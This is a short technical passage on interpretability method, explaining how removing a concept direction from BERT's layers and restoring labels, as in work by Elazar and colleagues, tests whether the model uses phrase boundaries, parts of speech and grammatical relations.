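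A researcher can reduce the problem by removing the direction at every later layer and at all token positions, refitting it at each layer because it changes from one layer to the next. Removing it just before the output also leaves fewer components that could compensate. In the BERT experiments, only the word-prediction layer came after the removal, so the lack of damage from removing phrase boundaries is fairly good evidence that this layer didn't need them. Earlier layers may already have used them, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

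Damage to the model's predictions is also ambiguous, because removal can delete other information that correlates with the concept. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back as extra input and retrained only the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so in the second case removal had deleted more than the grammatical relations.
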